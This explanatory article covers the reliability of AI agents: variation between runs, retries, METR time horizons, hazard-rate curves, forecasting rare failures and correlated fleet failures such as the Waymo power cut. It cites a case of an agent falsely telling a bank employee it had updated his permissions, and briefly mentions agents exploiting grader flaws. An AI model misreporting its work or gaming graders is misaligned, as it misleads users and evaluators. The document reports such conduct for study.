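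Much of this variation was harmless. Across all the tasks, the models were more consistent in which tools they used and in what order (0.87) than in the inputs they gave those tools (0.69). Differences in inputs, such as the wording of a search, had no clear link to failure, but differences in the sequence of tools did. Where a model kept closely to one sequence, 90% of its runs were correct, compared with 61% where it didn't. The final message to the user was almost never the same twice, even when the agent had taken the same steps, so a developer who compares only the messages will overestimate how much the agent's actions vary.

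### How runs come apart

Once two runs differ, they tend to grow further apart, but researchers disagree about when the important differences arise. Yagubyan found that 60% of the first differences between runs came in the first two steps, and recommends that developers monitor those steps. But the tasks took only two or three tool calls on average, so the first two steps were most of the run.

Lee found that, on longer tasks, successful and failed runs did not clearly differ in tool use until late in the run. For each task, Lee listed the tools that appeared in more than half of the successful runs, excluding runs by the model family under study, then scored how closely each run's tools matched the list on a scale from 0 to 1. When the same model both succeeded and failed at a task, its successful runs scored 0.06 higher on average than its failed ones. There was no clear gap halfway through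 the runs, but a small one appeared at the three-quarter mark and grew by the end.

Lee's explanation is that agents drift. After an agent called a tool outside the usual set, its next call was 23 percentage points more likely to be outside the set too, which more than doubled the normal rate. Each such call adds unhelpful text to what the model reads, which may make the agent less likely to return to the usual set.

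One example in the paper looks more like a single wrong turn than a gradual drift. In two runs at a task involving GitHub, a website for sharing code, the model GLM-4.6 made the same first five choices. In one run it then finished the task in six steps. In the other it fetched a web page at the sixth step, made 32 more unusual calls and stopped without writing the file it needed.

Cause and effect could also run the other way. An agent already in trouble may try unusual tools because the usual ones have stopped working, which would produce the same late gap. Lee acknowledges that some unmeasured factor could lead to both unusual tools and failure. To help settle the matter, the paper proposes copying a run at the point where it starts to drift, then steering one copy back towards the usual tools and leaving the other alone.

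If agents fail because they choose different plans on different runs, a plan that worked before should help. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested this by writing plans from an agent's earlier attempts, including what had gone wrong, and refining them after another round. GPT-5's pass^3 rose from 58% to 65%, and Kimi K2.5's from 38% to 42%, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 67% to 66%. The researchers suspect that the plans missed part of what Claude had done, because it often works through code, which makes changes that don't show on the screen.

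### Why not just try again?

Variation between runs may be an advantage if an agent can retry a task until it succeeds. On Thinkingbox, Kimi-K3 passed 94% of the tasks at least once in 20 runs, compared with 79% for Claude Opus 5, although Claude Opus 5 had the higher average success rate. If someone could pick out the successful runs, Kimi-K3 would be the more useful of the two. Even three attempts can be enough, since an agent with an 80% chance of success on each attempt has a 0.8% chance of failing all three.

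This works well for some kinds of programming. A coding agent can work on a separate copy of the program, automated tests can reject a bad attempt, and the developer can throw the copy away. Something has to recognise the good run, and the failed attempts must do no harm, but these conditions often don't hold elsewhere.

Failed runs can be hard to recognise. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed runs by 12 models. In 81% of them, the agent had changed at least one record and ended the conversation normally. In 67%, the last tool result contained no error message either. In one run, a bank employee asked for permission to make changes in an internal system that he could only view. The tool rejected the agent's request because he already had access, but the agent told him it had updated his permissions. He would probably have believed it until he tried to change something.

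Suppose a shop checks whether each of its agent's runs ended normally, changed a record and showed no error at the end, and retries until a run passes. If the check accepts every correct run and 67% of incorrect ones, an agent with an 80% chance of success per attempt would end up with the right result only 86% of the time. A perfect check would bring that close to 100%.

Better feedback makes retries more effective. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues allowed agents up to five retries on OSWorld, using the benchmark's grader to identify failures. When the agents were told only that they had failed, pass^3 rose from 45% to 56% for GPT-5 and from 36% to 50% for Kimi K2.5. When a simulated user also explained what was wrong, pass^3 rose to 63% for both models. GPT-5 did slightly better with one attempt and clearer instructions than with retries and no explanation.

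Failed attempts can also leave damage. In 43% of the failed runs that Li and colleagues examined, the agent had made unwanted changes, such as creating duplicate records. A benchmark erases these changes before the next run, so its pass@k score leaves out the work of cleaning up. In a real shop, the agent's second attempt starts from whatever the first one left, and if the first attempt already paid a refund, the second may pay it again. Yao and colleagues left out methods in which an agent reflects on a failure and starts over, because a real agent has only one chance to serve the customer.

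A shop could make retries safer by letting the agent work on a copy of the shop's records and applying the changes only after a check. This wouldn't help with actions that take effect outside the shop, such as sending an email. Retries also don't help with tasks that the agent always fails. After three failures, the shop may not know whether another attempt could succeed, and on long tasks each attempt can take a lot of time and computing power.

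Lee suggests restarting a run when it begins to look unusual, before it fails. Lee estimates that restarting the third of runs whose choice of tools is least typical would raise their success rate from 45% to 54%. This statistical projection assumes the new runs would follow the usual route as closely as successful ones do. The check happens three quarters of the way through a run, when the agent may already have changed records. Nobody knows in advance how long a live run will be, so a developer would need another way to decide when to check.

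Variation is also useful in training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success, so the model can learn from an occasional success. Li and colleagues trained the model Qwen3.8-27B this way, which raised its success rate on Thinkingbox from 52% to 61%. Milletarì and Kundu compared the model before and after training and found that its pass^k improved but its pass@20 hardly changed. The training therefore mainly made it more dependable on tasks it could already do some of the time.

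## How does success fall as tasks get longer?

If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each step right, and one wrong step spoils the result, it will complete a 20-step task 82% of the time (0.99^20) but a 100-step task only 37% of the time. A test of short tasks can therefore make an agent look much more reliable than it will be on long ones.

But a wrong step doesn't have to spoil the result. A coding agent that misspells the name of a function gets an error message when it runs the program, and it can correct the name. Suppose it notices and repairs nine errors in ten. Only one step in 1,000 then does lasting damage, and the agent completes the 100-step task about 90% of the time. With an error rate e per step and a repair rate r, the chance of completing n steps is

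(1 − e(1 − r))^n

Error recovery matters as much as the error rate. An agent that makes errors on 1% of steps completes a 100-step task 37% of the time. Halving the error rate to 0.5% raises this to 61%, and so does repairing half of the errors. An agent that repairs nine errors in ten can handle tasks about ten times as long as an agent that repairs none, with the same success rate.

To retry a step or repair a mistake, an agent needs a sign that something is wrong and a way to undo it. It is more likely to have both when programming than when handling refunds.

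The formula also assumes that errors on different steps are independent. Lee found that one unusual tool call made another more likely, which suggests that errors cluster. If they are concentrated in a few runs, more runs will have none, and the agent will complete more long tasks than the formula predicts. But a run that has gone wrong will be harder to rescue. Because per-step rates are only a rough guide, some researchers measure success on tasks of different lengths directly.

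### How METR measures time horizons

The best-known measurements come from METR, a research non-profit, which measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to do it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR's fitted curve predicts that the agent will succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is the same measure for an 80% success rate.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, and a program can grade the result. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt the tasks, then takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts (two hours, if the times are one hour and four hours). Where it has no reliable human times, it mostly uses expert estimates. An agent then attempts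 each task about six times, and reviewers look for attempts in which it exploited a flaw in the grader instead of doing the work.

Next, METR fits a curve to each agent's results. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR gives a formula equivalent to

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success and t is the human time for the task. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Statisticians call this curve log-logistic. If h is 10 hours and β is 1, the agent has a 91% chance at a one-hour task and a 20% chance at a 40-hour task. Rearranging the formula gives the horizon for any success rate:

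t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), or 2.5 hours in the example. A gentler slope puts the 50% and 80% horizons further apart. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found that 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β of about 0.86.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. It is often misread as the time an agent spends working, but agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR counts solving 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because anyone could split up the work. A long task, in METR's sense, is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only in light of the earlier ones.

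A model's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean an even chance at every two-hour task. METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and looked at its results on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### The latest estimates

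In January 2026 METR enlarged its test from 170 to 228 tasks. The first four rows below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*. The last comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), a post by a METR staff member.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (original version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
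| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was much shorter, a little over an hour by METR's figures. A manager who hears "12 hours" and gives the agent a day's work should expect it to fail about half the time, even if the work closely resembles METR's tasks.

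The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is so wide because the model was near the limit of what the test could measure. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks.

In November 2026, METR presented newer evaluations of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, along with more open-ended work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse on tasks that require judgement, and OpenAI reported that its models also did worse on its employees'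 real tasks.

METR's original paper found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, with a similar trend at 80%. Recent growth looks faster. Using the January 2026 tasks, METR estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024, compared with 165 and 109 days on the older tasks. The estimates depend on the choice of tasks, but horizons were growing several-fold a year on either set.

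### How much do the estimates depend on the method?

METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty. Changing the tasks and the software that runs the tests raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to about seven when METR left out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the total. The drop came almost entirely from a handful of tasks about making programs perform better, which the model is unusually good at. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, which makes it less likely that the model had seen the answers. METR suspects that the drop mostly shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

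The estimated horizons also depend on the shape of the curve fitted to the results. In one experiment, METR replaced Claude Opus 4.6's real results on tasks under 15 minutes with perfect scores. This lowered the estimated 50% horizon from 12 hours to nine and nearly doubled the 80% horizon, to over two hours. The real model had failed a few very easy tasks, and fitting a log-logistic curve to those failures makes the whole curve slope more gently, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. For recent models, METR found that other reasonable curves would lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

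METR's 80% horizon, the more relevant figure for someone who mainly needs dependable work, may therefore be too short, and its 50% horizon may be too long. Both adjustments are smaller than the confidence intervals.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, question METR's assumption that each doubling of the time a human needs for a task adds the same amount of difficulty. They instead estimated the relationship from data on 228 tasks and 26 models, and found that difficulty hardly changes between two-minute and 30-minute tasks but rises fairly steadily elsewhere. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although METR's chart shows both as the same tenfold jump.

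Nguyen and Fithian's estimates predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's approach on all 12 measures they tried. Much of the gain came from models of GPT-4's generation, whose horizons lie between two and 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the old and new curves are nearly the same. Nguyen and Fithian do not challenge the exponential trend, but they warn that longer tasks could bring another unusually flat or steep stretch, so a jump from 30 hours to 300 may not mean the same as earlier tenfold jumps.

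The human times are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. Some of the tasks that look longest probably do so because the people who tried them were slow or the expert guessed too high. One rough correction for this lowers the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though METR cannot rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction.

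METR's time horizons could instead be too low, because METR averages only successful human attempts, and people who gave up or got the answer wrong might have needed much longer. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, found that counting failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all models alike cancels out of the trend. The analysis could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people. If METR did, the hardest tasks would look shorter than they are, and the doubling time could also be wrong.

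The growth in horizons is thus better established than the length of any single horizon. A firm can reasonably expect next year's agents to handle much longer software tasks, but it shouldn't base its plans on the difference between a 10-hour horizon and a 15-hour one.

### Does the risk of failure stay constant?

A time horizon gives one point on the curve of success rate against task length. Estimating success on much shorter or longer tasks requires choosing the curve's shape. One way to do this is to consider whether and how the hazard rate changes during a task. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task, given no failure so far.

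The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that the hazard rate might be constant. An agent that had not yet failed would then be as likely to fail in the tenth hour as in the first. Its chance of success would halve each time the task grew by the length of its 50% horizon, which would therefore be its half-life. With a 50% horizon of T, its chance of success at a task of length t would be 0.5^(t/T). The agent with a 99% chance of success at each step is an example, with a half-life of 69 steps.

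Ord changed his mind in February 2026. As Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, explains, Gus Hamilton had reanalysed METR's data with the Weibull distribution, a standard tool for studying how long people survive or machines last. It adds a shape parameter, k:

chance of success = 0.5^((t/T)^k)

If k is 1, this is the constant-hazard curve. If k is above 1, the hazard rises with time, as it does for a machine that wears out. If k is below 1, the hazard falls, so the longer an agent has worked on a task without failing, the less likely it is to fail in the next hour.

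Ord was persuaded because k came out significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have been enough, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. The values clustered around 0.6, which means that the hazard ten hours into a task is about 40% of the hazard one hour in. For the people who attempted METR's tasks, k was about 0.37, so their hazard fell even more steeply.

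The table shows what these values imply for an agent or person with a 50% horizon of ten hours.

| Task length | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Typical model (k = 0.6) | Human value (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 99.9% | 98.5% | 94% |
| 1 hour | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| 10 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% |

For the same 50% horizon, a lower k means a higher success rate on very long tasks and a lower one on short tasks. If a person and an agent had the same horizon, the person, who has the lower k, would do better than the agent on a week's work but worse on an hour's.

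Ord reports that k changed little as models improved. Newer models had longer horizons because their hazard was lower throughout a task, rather than because it fell more steeply. He had expected Claude Opus 4.5 to have a more human-like k, because its 50% horizon was excellent but its 80% horizon was only average. Its k was similar to that of other models, which puzzled him. He suspects that the data for any one model are too noisy to support much interpretation.

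### Weibull or log-logistic?

METR's log-logistic curve also implies a declining hazard whenever β is below 1, as it is for a model whose 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon. The Weibull and log-logistic curves therefore broadly agree that the hazard declines, and they are hard to tell apart in the middle range, where most of the informative data lie. According to Ord, the log-logistic fits slightly better, but the two did about equally well when METR tested how well different curves predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting.

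Even the constant-hazard curve can be hard to distinguish from METR's on some data. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied both curves to AI models' results on Project Euler, a well-known collection of maths problems solved by programming. The two curves gave much the same ranking of the models and horizons of similar size.

The choice of curve becomes important at high success rates. For an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours, a constant hazard gives a 99% horizon of about nine minutes:

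10 hours × ln(0.99)/ln(0.5) ≈ 8.7 minutes

Under a Weibull curve with k = 0.6, the ratio of logarithms must be raised to the power 1/0.6, which reduces the 99% horizon to about 30 seconds. Ord puts the Weibull's 99% horizon at one-twentieth of the log-logistic's when both curves are fitted to METR's data. He slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, but he stresses that the data can't establish which curve is right and that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

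A refund that takes a clerk five minutes would fall within a 99% horizon of nine minutes but not one of 30 seconds, so the difference could decide whether a shop can let an agent work alone. This assumes that refunds are like METR's software tasks, which they may not be. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across kinds of work.

The evidence on very short tasks is mixed. METR notes that models occasionally fail very easy tasks, more often than its log-logistic curve predicts, which favours a curve that predicts more failures on short tasks. But the Weibull seems to predict too many failures for people. With the human value of k and a ten-hour horizon, it predicts that a skilled person fails 6% of one-minute tasks, while research on human reliability cited by METR suggests a failure rate of 0.5% to 1% on trivial tasks. This gap makes the formula's figure of 30 seconds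 for agents somewhat doubtful too.

Measuring the 99% horizon directly would settle the question, but METR doesn't publish one. The measurement would require many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and time. By the rule of three, an agent would have to complete about 300 independent tasks of the same length without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that it succeeds at least 99% of the time at that length. The tasks would also have to be almost free of faults. If two in every 100 had a wrong answer key, even an agent that solved every task correctly would score only 98%.

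These horizons should still lengthen as models improve. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a trend similar to those at 50% and 80%, and if k stays the same, every horizon grows in proportion. An agent with a 99% horizon of 30 seconds would need about seven doublings to reach one hour, which would take 20 to 30 months at METR's recent doubling times of 89 to 131 days. An agent with a 99% horizon of nine minutes would take 8 to 12 months.

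### Do agents become safer as they go?

A declining hazard might mean that agents make most of their serious mistakes early, when they interpret the instructions and choose a plan, and then have less to get wrong. Agents that repair their errors could also show this pattern if they learn more about the task as they work.

But METR's curves can't show this directly, because they use only whether each run passed or failed, not when it went wrong. The hazard rate comes from comparing tasks of different lengths, and a ten-hour task may be easier or harder than a one-hour task for reasons other than its length.

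The hazard can also appear to fall when no run is getting safer. Suppose half of an agent's jobs are familiar, with a 2% chance of failure in each hour, and half are unfamiliar, with a 30% chance. In the first hour, 16% of runs fail. After five hours, most of the unfamiliar jobs have failed, so the remaining runs are mainly familiar jobs. Only about 6% of the remaining runs fail in the sixth hour, although the hourly risk for each job has not changed.

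Repeated runs suggest that this sorting accounts for at least part of the decline. On about two-thirds of the tasks near its horizon, GPT-5 either passed every run or failed every run. Nguyen and Fithian found the same tendency across METR's data. When a model repeated a task, all its runs had the same result in 83% of cases. The figure would have been about 60% if success had depended only on the model and the length of the task, with each run independent.

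If agents really do settle in, a firm should supervise the beginning of each run most closely. If the decline comes from sorting, it would be more useful to find out which jobs the agent can't do and stop assigning them. Lee found that successful and failed runs differed clearly in their choice of tools only near the end, which is another reason not to assume that the later stages are safe.

*Beyond pass@1* (March 2026), a study of 23,392 episodes, finds that reliability falls faster than linearly as tasks become more complex. This finding and the declining hazard can both be true, because "faster than linearly" depends on the scale.

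We could test the agent with a ten-hour horizon and a k of 0.6 on four classes of task, each four times as long as the one before.

| Task length | Chance of success | Fall from the previous class |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 93% | – |
| 1 hour | 84% | 9 points |
| 4 hours | 67% | 17 points |
| 16 hours | 40% | 27 points |

Success drops by more from each task-length class to the next, but the drop per hour shrinks. Success falls by 15 points between 10 and 20 hours and by 9 points between 20 and 30. The hazard, which is the rate of failure among runs that have not yet failed, declines throughout.

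The size of the fall also depends on how a test measures reliability. If a test requires three successes in a row, and all tasks of a given length are equally hard, the same agent would score 80% on 15-minute tasks and 30% on four-hour tasks. That is a fall of 50 percentage points, compared with 26 for single runs.

Complexity is also different from length. Copying 1,000 records takes a person a long time but isn't complex, while a short change to a program may affect many parts that depend on one another. Five parts can interact in ten pairs and ten parts in 45, so opportunities for error can grow much faster than the number of parts. An agent's hazard could therefore fall with time on tasks of similar complexity and still be much higher on complex tasks than on simple ones.

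The results would truly conflict if failures became more frequent per hour as otherwise similar tasks got longer. To find out, researchers would need to run agents on similar tasks of different lengths and record when each failed run went irreparably wrong. Until then, a firm that has tested an agent on one-hour jobs has little basis for predicting its success on ten-hour jobs, and would do better to test it on some ten-hour jobs.

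## What changes when an agent handles thousands of cases a day?

A long task and a large number of short ones both give an agent more chances to fail. On a long task, one mistake that the agent doesn't repair can spoil all the work before it. But if a refund agent handling many separate requests gets one wrong, the other customers still get their money. Its success rate therefore stays the same as volume grows, while the number of failures rises.

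If each case has an independent chance p of failing, the chance of at least one failure in N cases is

1 − (1 − p)^N

A failure that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring in each case is 63% likely to appear at least once in 1,000 cases. The expected number of failures is the number of cases multiplied by the failure rate, so an agent that handles 10,000 requests a day for a shop and succeeds on 99.9% of them fails about ten times a day, or 3,650 times a year. That may still be fewer mistakes than the shop's staff made before. Whether it is acceptable depends mostly on how bad the worst mistakes are.

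### Why rare failures can cost the most

Suppose a shop's agent handles 10,000 refund requests a day. 1% of its refunds need correcting, which costs $5 each time, and one request in a million leads it to delete the shop's order records, which costs $1 million. The common failures cost $500 a day. The deletion happens about once every 100 days, so it costs $10,000 a day on average, 20 times as much. A trial of 1,000 requests has a 99.9% chance of missing it. The shop would then estimate that failures cost about 5 cents per request, when the true average is $1.05. Even that average may understate the risk to a small shop, which might not survive the first deletion.

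*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) says that a single action, such as deleting a production database, leaking sensitive data or making an irreversible payment, could dominate the risk from an agent. By the rule of three, it would take three million runs without such an action to show that it happens less than once in a million requests. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate the rate of rare failures from smaller tests.

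One way to estimate a rare failure rate with fewer runs is importance sampling, which fills the test with cases that are likely to fail and then corrects for how often they appear. If gift-card orders make up 1% of real requests but half of the test, each gift-card failure counts as one-fiftieth of a failure. Kim, Gu and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University used this method in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) to test three small language models on school maths problems with interchangeable names and numbers. In the best case, it needed 156 times fewer runs than ordinary random testing to produce an equally precise estimate.

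The method works only if the tester can find the cases that fail. If the test rarely includes an important group of these cases, the estimate can be badly wrong. Provoking severe failures can also be dangerous unless the agent is working on a copy of the shop's records.

### Forecasting failures that a test hasn't produced

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) takes a different approach, based on near misses. A model may answer a dangerous question safely in a test, yet give a harmful answer once in every 1,000 attempts at the same question. The researchers call this chance the question's elicitation probability. Even when a test produces no failures, some questions have higher elicitation probabilities than others, and the researchers use the highest ones to estimate the risk of failure across a much larger number of questions.

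The method has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of every query in the test.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which is higher for riskier queries.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each one, work out the share of queries that score at least as high, and fit a straight line to the logarithm of that share.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, which gives a forecast for the riskiest of n queries.

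The equation of the line is ln(1/n) = aψ + b, where a and b come from the fit. The straight line is an assumption, but it has some support in extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in large samples. If the assumption holds, −ln p shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

Suppose a shop tests 1,000 refund requests and estimates, for each one, the chance p that its agent will pay the refund twice. The ten riskiest requests range in rarity from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. If −ln p falls by a quarter across that range, the forecast is that it will fall by a quarter again between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, and so on for rarer requests.

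| Riskiest request in | −ln p | Chance of paying twice | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | 0.01% | test |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.1% | test |
| 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.6% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 3.89 | 2.1% | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 2.91 | 5.4% | forecast |

The shop may care more about whether any customer gets a double refund. To calculate that risk, it would multiply together every request's chance of not failing and subtract the result from one. Jones and colleagues found that this combined risk can be high even when no single request is very risky.

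They tested their forecasts mainly on attempts to get Claude models to explain how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From tests of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast how likely the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 queries was to succeed. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast 90,000. Forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

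A forecast that may be wrong by a factor of ten can separate a serious risk from a negligible one, but it is too rough to decide how many staff the shop needs to correct mistakes. The method may also take a lot of computation for agents. In most of the experiments, the researchers looked for one specific harmful sentence, whose probability they could calculate without generating any text. When they counted any harmful answer, they had to generate 100 to 500 answers per query. An agent can reach a double refund by many routes, so the shop would probably need to run each request many times. At around 1,000 runs each, barely enough to notice a 0.1% chance, its test of 1,000 requests would take a million runs. The shop could skip some of these runs by stopping early on requests that look safe, since only the ten riskiest affect the forecast.

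### When the forecast is too low

The method assumes that the test and later use have the same mix of queries. Even when they do, a test can miss a rare kind of query. If one order in 10,000 involves a foreign gift card, a test of 1,000 orders has a 90% chance of containing none. The agent might refund every such order twice, and no calculation based on the other orders would reveal it.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found that forecasts can also be too low for real requests. They took messages marked as toxic that people had sent to a chatbot, and forecast the highest chance that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried. In one example, which they chose for its large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

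The researchers also applied the method to an agent, apparently for the first time, though it was a small simulated one rather than a language model with tools. It had to cross a grid to reach a goal while avoiding traps. Only 0.15% of the layouts contained traps, so a test of 96 layouts usually included none with traps, while a set of 1,920 included about three. The researchers chose these numbers to make the forecast fail, then trained the agent so that its results on ordinary layouts would better predict its worst results.

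The new training reduced the squared error of the forecast by a factor of 14, about the same as ordinary extra training in reaching the goal (a factor of 15). It had a clear advantage only when the researchers also applied a simple correction to the forecasts, which raised the factors to 52 for the new training and 26 for the ordinary training. For a refund agent, a developer would first need a large supply of the rare cases to train on, which the developer lacks.

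### When failures arrive together

The formula 1 − (1 − p)^N assumes that each case fails or succeeds independently of the others. But the shop's 10,000 conversations a day may all use the same model, instructions and payment system, and a fault in any of these can make many conversations fail at once.

Two agents can both fail on 1% of requests even though one fails at random and the other fails on every request one day in 100 and works perfectly on the other 99.

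| | Random failures | All failures on one day in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per day | 100 | 100 |
| Typical day | 90 to 110 | 0 |
| Worst day in 100 | about 125 | 10,000 |
| Chance of no failures in a 30-day trial | practically zero | 74% |

If the shop's staff can correct 150 refunds a day, they can easily keep up with the first agent's mistakes. They would need more than two months to clear the backlog from the second agent's bad day.

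Most real agents will fall somewhere between the two. If r is the correlation between the failures of any two cases, the standard deviation of the daily number of failures is

√(N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) × r])

With 10,000 cases a day and a 1% failure rate, the standard deviation of the daily number of failures is about 10 when r, the correlation between failures, is zero and 995 when r is one. A correlation of only 0.01 raises it to 100. The shop would struggle to notice such a weak correlation by comparing individual cases, but it would see days with 200 or 300 failures.

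One reason failures are correlated is that every copy of a model shares the same weaknesses. In the maths tests at Carnegie Mellon, 82% of one model's failures on a problem about coloured balls came when the fraction in the question was 2/7. Another model made 86% of its errors on a recipe problem when the ratio of sugar to water ended in 1, because it wrongly converted cups into teaspoons. Taking the most common of 16 answers removed many random errors but not these. Such a weakness causes few failures while the input that triggers it is rare, but if a shop launches a promotion that triggers it, thousands of requests could fail on the same day.

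Using a second model to check an agent's work may help less than expected, even if that model comes from another company. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. A model that checks another's work may therefore approve the errors that both would make. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasts of real events. Across 568 questions, the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, although the models may have seen some of the answers in training.

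Researchers disagree about how much of this comes from similar training. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that models will fail together on hard questions even if nothing else connects them, so how much agreement counts as "excess" depends on how a researcher accounts for difficulty. Whatever the cause, a shop's backup model is likely to struggle with many of the cases the first one failed on.

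Copies of an agent can also cause trouble by all making the same reasonable choice. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents chose between two services. A group could complete eight jobs if at least six agents used one service and at least two used the other. Agents that received the same information tended to choose the same service, which left capacity unused. Giving each agent a different random number reduced the loss. Giving all nine the same number helped much less, although in two of the models the agents chose each service about as often overall as they did with different numbers.

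### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco caused this kind of joint failure in Waymo's driverless taxis. The cars all run the same software and refer some decisions to people, as many AI agents do, although they are not language-model agents. The power cut affected up to 130,000 customers and put out traffic lights at major intersections. Waymo cars stopped mid-ride, and some stood in the street with their hazard lights flashing, according to Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025).

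Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars' software was already designed to treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, where drivers take turns. Occasionally, though, a car requests confirmation before it proceeds. That Saturday the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals successfully, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused the service, told the cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves.

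Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when it began operating, and it reports that they worked in smaller power cuts. It doesn't give the number of requests or the length of the delays, but invented figures can show why fleet size matters. Suppose one person can answer 20 requests an hour, and each car makes two an hour during a power cut. One person can then support a fleet of ten cars. If a fleet of 1,000 cars normally makes 100 requests an hour, ten people are enough, because they can answer 200. In a power cut, the same fleet makes 2,000 requests an hour. After one hour, 1,800 requests are unanswered, and a car that asks for help will wait nine hours.

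Axios reported in *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) that the power cut also disrupted mobile networks, and warned that robotaxis can become a hazard when they lose contact with the people who support them. Stanford CIS, a research centre on technology and law, noted in a commentary that some stalled robotaxis were blocking others. Staff may then need to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car's request separately.

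A success rate per traffic light would have missed most of this, since the cars got through thousands of them. The failure was in the arrangement for the few decisions they didn't make alone. Waymo responded by giving the cars more information about power cuts so that they can proceed more decisively. This should reduce the number of requests, but it also means that if the new rule is wrong in some situation, many cars may make the same mistake with nobody checking.

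A refund agent could cause a similar jam if the shop's payment provider went down and every conversation ended with a request for a human. The shop could prepare by having the agent tell customers that refunds are delayed and queue their requests, instead of passing each one to staff.

### Do more agents help?

Organisations can also split a job among several agents. This might catch more errors or create new ones through miscommunication between the agents.

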